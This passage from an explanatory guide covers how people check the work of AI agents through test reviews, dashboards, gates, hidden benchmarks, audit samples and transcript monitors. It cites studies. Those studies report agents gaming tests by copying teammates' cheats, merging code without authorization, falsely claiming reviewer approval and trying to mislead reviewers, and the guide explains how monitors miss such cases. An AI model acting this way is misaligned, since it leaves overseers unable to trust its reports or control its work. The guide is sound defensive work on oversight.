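If 1.8% of sessions contain a severe case and each session carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one severe case in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.982^*n*. That chance passes 50% at 39 sessions and reaches 84% at 100. At the 0.1% rate of Transluce's own sessions, the chance over 100 sessions is under 10%.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a week and someone spends five minutes checking each report against the transcript, or about 83 hours in total. At the higher rate, there are 18 severe cases, so finding each one takes about 4.6 hours of checking. At the lower rate, there is only one, and finding it takes all 83 hours. If the check catches every severe case and an undetected one takes 20 hours to repair, checking every report is worthwhile only at the higher rate.

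A company therefore needs to estimate its own rate, and Transluce's figures may be a poor substitute. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which inspired the overselling category, predicts that such behavior will be more common and more visible in work like its author's, where agents run unattended for long periods on tasks that are hard to check. Overnight loops resemble that work more than they resemble an ordinary session with a developer watching.

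### What to ask for besides the pass mark

Some checks take much less than five minutes. The quickest is to list every test the agent changed, removed or marked to be skipped, along with the number of tests that ran before and after. A program can produce this list from the project's version history, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. In the example above, the list would show that the number of tests fell from 200 to 199, which the 100% pass rate doesn't show. Agents often have good reasons to change a test, such as when the feature it covers no longer exists, so the reviewer should ask about a listed change rather than automatically reject it.

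The reviewer should also ask for the code to be run on tests that the agent did not write and has not seen. Agents' own tests are often weak. A compiler engineer quoted by Luu describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". For the independent tests, SpecBench suggests using several features together and including invalid inputs that the program should reject. Luu recommends *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many varied inputs and looks for failures. Luu says that even a fuzzer written by a language model finds real bugs in most projects within minutes, although it misses basic cases unless a person directs it.

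More tests will not show whether anyone can maintain the code. To find out, someone has to read at least part of it, and METR's five kinds of failure are a reasonable checklist.

Finally, the reviewer should ask for a demonstration in the environment where people will use the software. In an earlier version of their study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own, but training a full model with it was no faster or did not work. Ideally, the reviewer runs the demonstration, following steps the agent wrote down. For a bug fix, the reviewer reproduces the bug in the old version, then repeats the same steps in the new one. Luu exposed the false video by trying to reproduce the bug by hand.

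## Reading dashboards that sum up many agents

A company that runs hundreds of agents usually tracks them on a dashboard, a page of summary figures such as the share of tasks completed this week or the number of pull requests merged. The checks described so far assume that someone can rerun the program behind a score. But a dashboard figure may summarize thousands of pieces of work of many kinds, and the managers who act on it may never have seen any of them.

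### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 tasks a month, some easy and some hard.

| | Successes in January | Successes in June |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 450 of 500 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Hard tasks | 250 of 500 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All tasks | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

The agents got worse at both kinds of task, but the overall success rate rose by six points because the share of easy tasks grew from half to four fifths. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Applying June's success rates to January's mix of tasks removes the effect of the change in mix and gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5%, 7.5 points lower than in January.

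This can happen without anyone trying to improve the figure. Staff may stop giving agents hard tasks after seeing them fail, or a team may split one large task into five small ones. The correction works only if someone sorts the tasks by difficulty before the agents attempt them. Anyone who sorts them afterwards will tend to call a task hard because an agent failed at it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a real example of an average that depends on the mix of contributors. It measures how many pull requests in the public AI repositories of 224 organizations received a formal review from a person other than the author. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically reviewed less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific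 people account for most of it. Among the contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A manager who saw only the 8.1-point gap might write a new rule for all AI-written code, when it would be better to talk to a handful of colleagues.

An average can also hide rare failures. In its study of real coding sessions, Transluce looked for severe *monitor evasion* as well as overselling, and its headline figure for severe evasion was around 2% of sessions. The severe cases include agents that merged code without authorization and agents that falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. A dashboard that counts merged pull requests would count each unauthorized merge as a success.

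### Counting what agents produce

The simplest dashboard figure is a count of output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

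The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people weren't cutting the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and found an increase of about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in early 2026 that affected all developers at once, and the researchers couldn't determine whether AI caused it. The average also combines very different cases. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish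 from no effect.

The count also missed a large change in who was checking the code:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests meanwhile grew 3.1-fold. If the two comparisons start from the same months, the number of pull requests that go in without any human review has grown about ninefold.

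This makes the flat revert rate harder to interpret, because developers revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code is to maintain, so they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They add that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplishes. The company was also close to a best case, with many new repositories and no limit on AI spending. The study is good evidence that developers with AI can merge far more code without an immediate rise in the revert rate, but it doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

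*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to answering that question because it measures output at several stages. The researchers used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Commits, which are saved changes to the code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The increase was smaller at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, it was 50% for new projects and 30% for software releases. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

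Their explanation is that people still do part of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking it, and that AI is a poor substitute for that part. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the formula economists normally use, if coding *C* and human work *H* matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

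output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Suppose coding and human work both start at 1 and are weighted equally, an assumption made for illustration. If coding rises 2.8-fold and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited coding, output rises by only 26%. A count taken early in the process can therefore keep climbing long after it has almost stopped affecting the result.

Counting releases doesn't measure value either, since one release may fix a spelling mistake and another may contain a year's work. Total usage is closer to what matters, but it may take longer to change, and new apps partly compete for the same people's time. The results do not contradict those of He and colleagues, because a merged pull request falls between a commit and a release. Someone designing a dashboard should count the latest stage they can measure reliably.

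### Counting how much people use AI

Some companies count AI use instead of output, because use is easy to record and many employers now demand it. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of all employees, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

But using AI costs money. At the company in the study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending on the tool per pull request rose about 12-fold. On a chart of AI use alone, this would have looked like a success. The extra output may well have been worth the money, but a person would have to compare the two figures to find out.

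Ranking people by how much they use AI can also mislead. The heaviest users in the study gained the most, but productive developers also use more AI because they have more work to give it, so He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. An employee can also climb the ranking by having an agent read files it doesn't need or do the same job twice.

The share of code written by AI is a similar figure. At this company, the share of pull requests labeled "created by AI" rose from almost nothing to about 90%, though the researchers could not observe how the company applied the label. Even an accurate share would not distinguish a change that a developer planned in detail and read twice from one that nobody looked at. The share is more useful for planning, because it indicates how much code may need review from someone who did not write it.

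### Targets in the English health service

Managers ran large organizations using a few summary figures long before AI, and one of the best-measured cases is the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the government gave each local NHS organization, called a trust, a public rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on a few targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job.

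*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported figures before and after the targets were introduced. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) made the same comparison in more detail for ambulances, which had to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

| Measure | Before | After |
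|---|---|---|
| Emergency department patients who spent over four hours there | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) |
| Patients waiting over nine months for a planned admission | 185,000 (March 1998) | 41 (March 2005) |
| Ambulance trusts that met the eight-minute target | 3 of 32 (2000–01) | 26 of 31 (2004–05) |

A comparison with Wales suggests that much of the ambulance improvement was real and that the ratings helped cause it. The Welsh service had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings, and it still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

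But some of the English improvement was false. The health inspectorate counted the calls that each trust recorded at each response time. Normally the count declines gradually, with some noise, as the times get longer. In some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then fell sharply, because staff had "corrected" the times of slightly late arrivals. The inspectors used the number of calls in the minute before the eight-minute limit to predict the number in the minute after it, then compared the prediction with the actual number. They found corrections in about a third of trusts.

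The inspectorate also estimated that the largest corrections would have improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20%, so most of the gain would remain even in the worst cases. Bevan and Hamblin worried more about the definitions. Trusts decided for themselves which calls might be life-threatening, and the share they put in this category varied fivefold between trusts. A trust could therefore improve its percentage by changing which calls it counted as life-threatening.

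The emergency department figures had similar problems. In a longer paper on the same targets, Bevan and Hood (2006) report that in 2004–05 hospitals recorded 96% of patients as leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients said so in an independent survey. The 19-point gap seems too large to be explained by patients misremembering. Some hospitals kept arriving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit, which stopped those ambulances from answering other calls.

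Other harms appeared where no target applied, as the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts. Eye clinics in Bristol met their target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and an estimated total of at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of the policy, reports that hospitals also met waiting-time targets partly by treating the patients who had waited longest before those in more urgent need.

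Bevan and Hood say that nobody would want to return to the waits that patients faced before the targets, but they complain that a met target looks the same in four situations. All may be well. The measured work may have improved at the expense of other work. Staff may have hit the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or they may have missed it and changed the data. Nobody systematically audited the figures, so nobody knows how common each situation was.

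Definitions matter just as much when agents do the work. If a customer-service dashboard counts a conversation as resolved once the customer has been silent for a day, it counts a customer who gives up as a success. Readers of the dashboard should ask what the exact rule is and how many customers came back with the same problem.

### Failures that spread from agent to agent

In the ambulance case, staff at each trust could have started correcting times independently. Agents that read one another's work can also copy a bad method directly, and when they do, several fail together.

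In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing special cases for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

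Only 7% of agents working alone did this. In the team experiment, agents also had a file showing their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labelled submissions "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. In the first round, when this file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

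When the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate only from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, and 82% did if the file labelled the cheat as accepted.

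Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Here the code had no labels. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

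An average over those two problems would not describe either of them. The second result also shows that a large sample can mislead. If 3,055 independent attempts produce no failures, a person can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% (three divided by the number of attempts). Someone who had run only the second problem would have drawn that conclusion and been badly wrong about the first. The attempts were not independent, because the agents all worked on the same problem and could see their neighbours' work.

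The same thing makes a dashboard average less reliable than its sample size suggests. When *n* agents work in teams of *m* and a share *p* of them fail, the standard error of the failure rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)),

where *r* is the correlation between two agents in the same team. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if a whole team always fails or succeeds together. With 1,000 agents, a failure rate of 5% and no correlation, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. If the agents work in teams of 100 and *r* is 0.5, it is 4.9 points, and the 1,000 agents provide only as much information about the failure rate as 20 independent ones. A manager who sees 5% this week should not be surprised by 1% or 12% next week, even if nothing about the agents has changed.

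The average also doesn't show where the failures are. Fifty failures spread over ten teams call for a different response from 50 in one team, where someone probably needs to find the first bad submission and everything built on it. Listing each team's failure rate is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Vaid's experiments have limits. The researcher planted the first cheat in most of them, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some evidence suggests that cheating also spreads under less artificial conditions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents with a shared memory. The agents tested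 the rule against cheating, concluded that nobody was enforcing it, and behaved the same way in independent runs.

In December 2026, the programmer Daine Mawer looked for the effect in a more ordinary setting and did not find it. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes 200 runs in which Claude Code had to fix a failing test in a small library for online shops. Two tests of the function that adds sales tax fit a rate of 15%, but a third required 116 for an input of 100, so an agent could satisfy all three only by writing a special case or changing the tests. In some runs, the code already contained a special case for another input, with a comment that a reviewer had approved it. Mawer judged the final files, not the agents' own summaries, and found that no agent had hardcoded the answer.

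The two studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the results:

- **Models.** Mawer used only Claude models, and the one Claude model in Vaid's study never cheated either. That doesn't make the whole family immune, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
- **The example.** Vaid's agents saw working code for the very problem they had to solve. Mawer's saw a special case for a different input, which showed that someone had tolerated the practice but did not supply the answer.
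- **Who wrote it.** Mawer wrote the planted cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.
- **The rule for acceptance.** Vaid's teams had a sentence stating that passing code would be accepted, and a file showing that this had happened. Mawer's agents worked alone, with a request to get the tests passing.

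Mawer thinks the last difference matters most and advises teams to fix their rules for accepting work. Vaid's comparison with and without the acceptance sentence supports that advice, but Mawer's runs can't, because too many things changed at once. Those runs also all used one small library and one family of models, so 200 clean runs are much weaker evidence than clean runs on 200 different projects would be.

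Mawer was more worried that no agent removed the old special case in the 80 runs where it was in the code the agent was working on. A dashboard that counts passing tests would keep counting the special-cased test as a pass.

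## Adding measures, gates and samples of the work

If one number is not enough, an overseer can measure more things, read some of the work, or have another AI model read it. Adding measures usually takes the least human time, since a program can compute them for every attempt. But an agent that can raise one score without serving the goal can often raise three scores the same way.

### Gates and combined scores

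The simplest arrangement is to have one score to improve and limits on everything else, as Ng recommends for running time. Each limit is a *gate*, a requirement that the work must meet to count at all, whatever its score. For the invoice program described earlier, the score could still be the share of invoices read correctly, with gates requiring that no amount is wrong by more than $10 and that the payroll program still works. The agent then can't make up for an $89,100 error by reading 50 more invoices correctly, but it also has no reason to do better than the gates require.

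*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what gates add to a test score. The researchers collected requirements that maintainers of open-source projects had raised in code review, such as keeping an old interface working, and built 303 repair tasks around them, each with a separate test for the requirement. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, and 221 of these (34%) failed the separate test. The agents' instructions included the requirement, so stating a requirement does not remove the need to test for it. The failure rate is probably lower in everyday work, because the researchers designed every task so that a repair could pass the ordinary tests and still violate the requirement.

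A combined score suits measures that people are willing to trade against each other, such as speed and cost, and it rewards improvement in all of them. Someone has to choose the weights, though. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by regression from fewer than 100 human ratings. With one of the two judge models tested, the combined score agreed with people better than every alternative on all five tasks, but the best Kendall correlation was only 0.38. Ignoring ties, this means the score and the human ratings put two items in the same order about 69% of the time.

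Weighted sums also let a strength in one area offset a failure in another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer health questions, using a reward that added up the points for each item on a checklist. Training raised the model's checklist score on a separate benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1. On the same questions, its score on physician-written criteria that were kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

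The researchers could see the cause before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss without rewording the criteria. A fuller version of this method reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model, which scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left a lot out.

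A longer checklist does not solve the problem either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three strong AI judges compare a trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for content an answer should include, and under 9% was for penalizing errors or unwanted content. People can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong.

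Errors in the measure matter too, because a model optimized against it learns to exploit them. In the same study, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the checklist items that a weak grader had newly begun to credit during training. The share of these medical items that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A measure's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once models are optimized against it.

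*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a form of this problem in which the components of a combined score move apart, which a rising total can hide. An easy precaution is to log every component along with the total, as Amazon's team did for its book clusters. Another is to keep changing the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes one way to do this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model does not keep optimizing the same checklist.

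### Measures the agent never sees

A person can also compute a measure without showing it to the agent, as in a held-out test. Because the agent never sees the score, it can't tailor its work to the score or learn from it, so hidden measures are better for checking work than for guiding it.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden scores on long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both, the final work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the researchers had graded only the visible cases.

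The visible score was still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score gained about half as much as picking the best attempt in hindsight. So a person may be able to rely on the visible score to pick the better version and still badly overestimate how good that version is.

The gap averaged 10.6 points where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones and 23.8 points where they differed by design. Someone who sets aside a random tenth of the data will catch memorized answers, but may miss a program that fails on a new supplier's invoices. Ideally, the hidden measure tests something the visible one leaves out. This is worth doing even when the visible tests cover security. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones.

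Telling agents to check their work more carefully was not a substitute for the hidden cases. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished runs one more hour and told some agents to test each change on the visible cases and keep the original unless the change did better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without the instruction, but scored no better on the hidden cases.

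A hidden measure also becomes less reliable as a check the more it is used. In the production procedure of *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), hidden tests that fail become visible so that the agent can fix the problem. This is sensible, but those tests can no longer provide an independent check, so someone has to write new ones. A hidden measure loses its independence more slowly if a person keeps rejecting versions that do badly on it until one does well.

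### Ten alignment failures and a geometric mean

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used gates, a combined score and a hidden measure in the same loop. The study asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests (*jailbreaks*). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

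The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each behavior. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The combined score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If any share was zero or negative, the combined score was zero, so a method could not make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

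Several other checks applied:

- **Capability gates.** The trained model also took tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The evaluator disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval on any of them lay entirely below the original model's.
- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw its questions or their scores on it. The main text says the agents' briefing did not mention this benchmark, but an appendix lists a note about it among the briefing's contents.
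- **Descriptions fixed before results.** Before training, the agent wrote a short paper explaining the method, the data and the reasons for expecting it to work. The system froze this text, so the agent could not invent a better explanation once it knew the score.
- **Code review by a second model.** One reviewer checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the description matched the code. Any later edit to the code required a new approval.

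The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Because the researchers then used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, they ran the final test with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model in almost every comparison.

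The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviors for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The most useful experiment for someone designing a metric removed most of the metric. One team of agents worked on *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, but received a score on only one of the three usual benchmarks. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, and −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two. An ordinary average would be

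(70.9 − 11.9 + 2.0) / 3 = 20.3%,

which looks like modest progress. The study's combined score would be zero, because one benchmark got worse. Even if the −11.9% had been another 2.0%, the geometric mean would have been only 6.6%. The team that optimized all three benchmarks reached 79%.

A larger repeat gave much the same result. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark as its score, and trained 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when tested on three related measures that its team had not optimized, each team's winning method changed the average by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the benchmark results alone would not have shown.

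This repeat also shows why the study needed gates. The easiest way to look safe on a jailbreak benchmark is to refuse everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required at least 58%.

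The agents' search can also produce submissions that barely pass a gate. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest score was 48.02, but that submission failed because the model refused too much. The best passing score was 21.61. That submission's estimated rate of unnecessary refusal was slightly worse than the limit, and it passed only because its margin of error just reached the limit. With 340 submissions, a few are likely to pass a gate by luck, so the winner should take the gate's test again on new questions.

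The capability gates had a similar weakness. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, they usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The loss is probably real, although no single comparison could establish it. Chen and colleagues say that passing the gate rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

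With a geometric mean, a single benchmark that has almost no room for improvement can set the whole score to zero. In their runs on larger models, the researchers scored ten behaviors at once, so they took the geometric mean only over those that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. Closing 40% of the gap on each of five of the ten behaviors then gives a score of 20%. This version treats a behavior that gets much worse the same as one that does not change, so it needs a separate gate against regressions, which the researchers included.

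It is also unclear how much the agents gained by continuing to climb the leaderboard. On deception, where a lower audit rating is safer, the untrained model received 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers present this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each behavior.

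In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent optimized the Petri score itself, which made the audit part of the target rather than the independent test it had been in the main experiments.

After the runs, another monitor searched the transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. Together they identified 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fit more than one description). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

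The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitor could detect. If the monitor caught half of the cheating, the true figure would be about 4.9%. Chen and colleagues judged that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could do more damage.

### How many items to read

An *audit sample* is a random selection of finished work that a person or a second system examines in full. Its advantage over another metric is that the examiner does not have to decide beforehand exactly what to look for.

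If a share *p* of the items has a problem, *n* random items are all free of problems with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

At the 2.4% rate in Anthropic's study, the right-hand side is 123.3, so the reader needs 124 items.

| Share of items with a problem | Items to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
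|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours |
| 2.4% | 124 | 10.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

The earlier rule for a clean sample, three divided by the number of items, comes from the same formula. If *p* is the highest problem rate that would still give a reader *n* clean items 5% of the time, then (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *p* is about 3/*n*. The problem rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 clean items, or 2.4% after 124.

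These figures assume that the reader recognizes every problem. A reader who notices only 80% of them needs 155 items at the 2.4% rate. Finding a problem also takes a smaller sample than measuring how common it is. A sample of 124 would contain three problems on average, and a reader who found exactly three could conclude only that the rate is probably between about 0.5% and 7%.

The sample must be random because the calculation depends on every item being equally likely to be chosen. If the agent picks the examples, it may pick its best work, and a person who reads whatever looks odd will miss problems that look normal. Even a fixed rule, such as reading every tenth item, can fail if the agent can learn the rule or if the work follows a similar cycle. The safest method is to draw the sample after the work is finished, using a program the agent can't influence. When agents copy from one another,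 the sample should also cover many separate teams, since 124 items from one team may all share the same fault.

The top-scoring items deserve a separate review, partly because they are the ones people will use. If an agent made 700 attempts and the company will use only the best, a random sample of 124 has an 18% chance of including it. Problems that raise the score are also more common among high-scoring items. If 2.4% of attempts involve cheating and each of those has a 20% chance of landing in the top 1%, they make up 48% of the top 1%.

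A reader estimating the overall rate should keep the two groups separate, because the ten best attempts are weak evidence about the other 690, whether five of them contain cheating or none do. In Anthropic's study, someone who read only the top three methods on each leaderboard would have found one of the 39 cases.

### Having other models read the transcripts

A language model can read every transcript, including the steps that don't show in the finished work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists two tools for this, Docent and Inspect Scout. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent and found agents taking shortcuts that their accuracy scores had not revealed. Transcript review also showed that an agent supplied with one benchmark had some of that benchmark's questions among its worked examples. The evaluation of that agent was already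 finished, and the results had to be discarded.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 24 of 1,000 transcripts contain a problem, and assume the model flags 75% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a problem | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Has no problem | 49 | 927 | 976 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are correct, although the model wrongly flags just 5% of the honest transcripts. If it wrongly flagged 1%, 64% of its flags would be correct. Treating the share of transcripts flagged as the problem rate would give 6.7%, almost three times the true figure. A person should therefore check the flags before acting on them, which takes 5.6 hours at five minutes per flag.

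Long transcripts make false alarms more likely. The monitor in Anthropic's study divided each transcript into chunks, rated each chunk for suspicion, and used the highest rating. If an honest transcript has 20 chunks and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the whole transcript has an 18% chance of a false alarm. This is a good reason to review more thoroughly whatever the first pass flags, as Chen and colleagues did.

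Checking flags doesn't find the six problems the model missed. In *OWE-Bench*, models read all 2,912 runs and people confirmed every case that was counted, for a total of 38 attempts to exploit the task or its grader. The confirmed cases are reliable, but someone has to read a random sample of the runs the models cleared to estimate how many they missed. In the example above, a person would need to read 366 of the 933 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. This is fewer than the formula for sample size gives, because the sample is a large part of the total. If the person read only 100 and found nothing, about 26 of the 933 could still contain problems.

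*Transect* (2026), which describes a system for analysing long transcripts, warns that these model-based scanners can overstate their confidence and that people may read too much into the results. Some critics go further and argue that using one model to check another only moves the problem, since someone must then check the checker. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) replies that an imperfect signal at a reasonable cost is still worth having. That seems right, as long as a person examines enough transcripts to estimate the checker's error rates. No further checker is then needed, at least for problems that a person can recognize.

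If a reviewer must approve an agent's work before it is scored, the review is a gate, and the agent has a reason to tailor its writing to the reviewer. In Anthropic's study, one agent planned to emphasize in its description that its training data was "genuinely generic", when the data copied a benchmark. An agent has less opportunity to adapt to a reviewer that reads the transcripts later and never reports back to it. Using a reviewer model from a different developer may also help, because two copies of the same model are more likely to overlook the same things.

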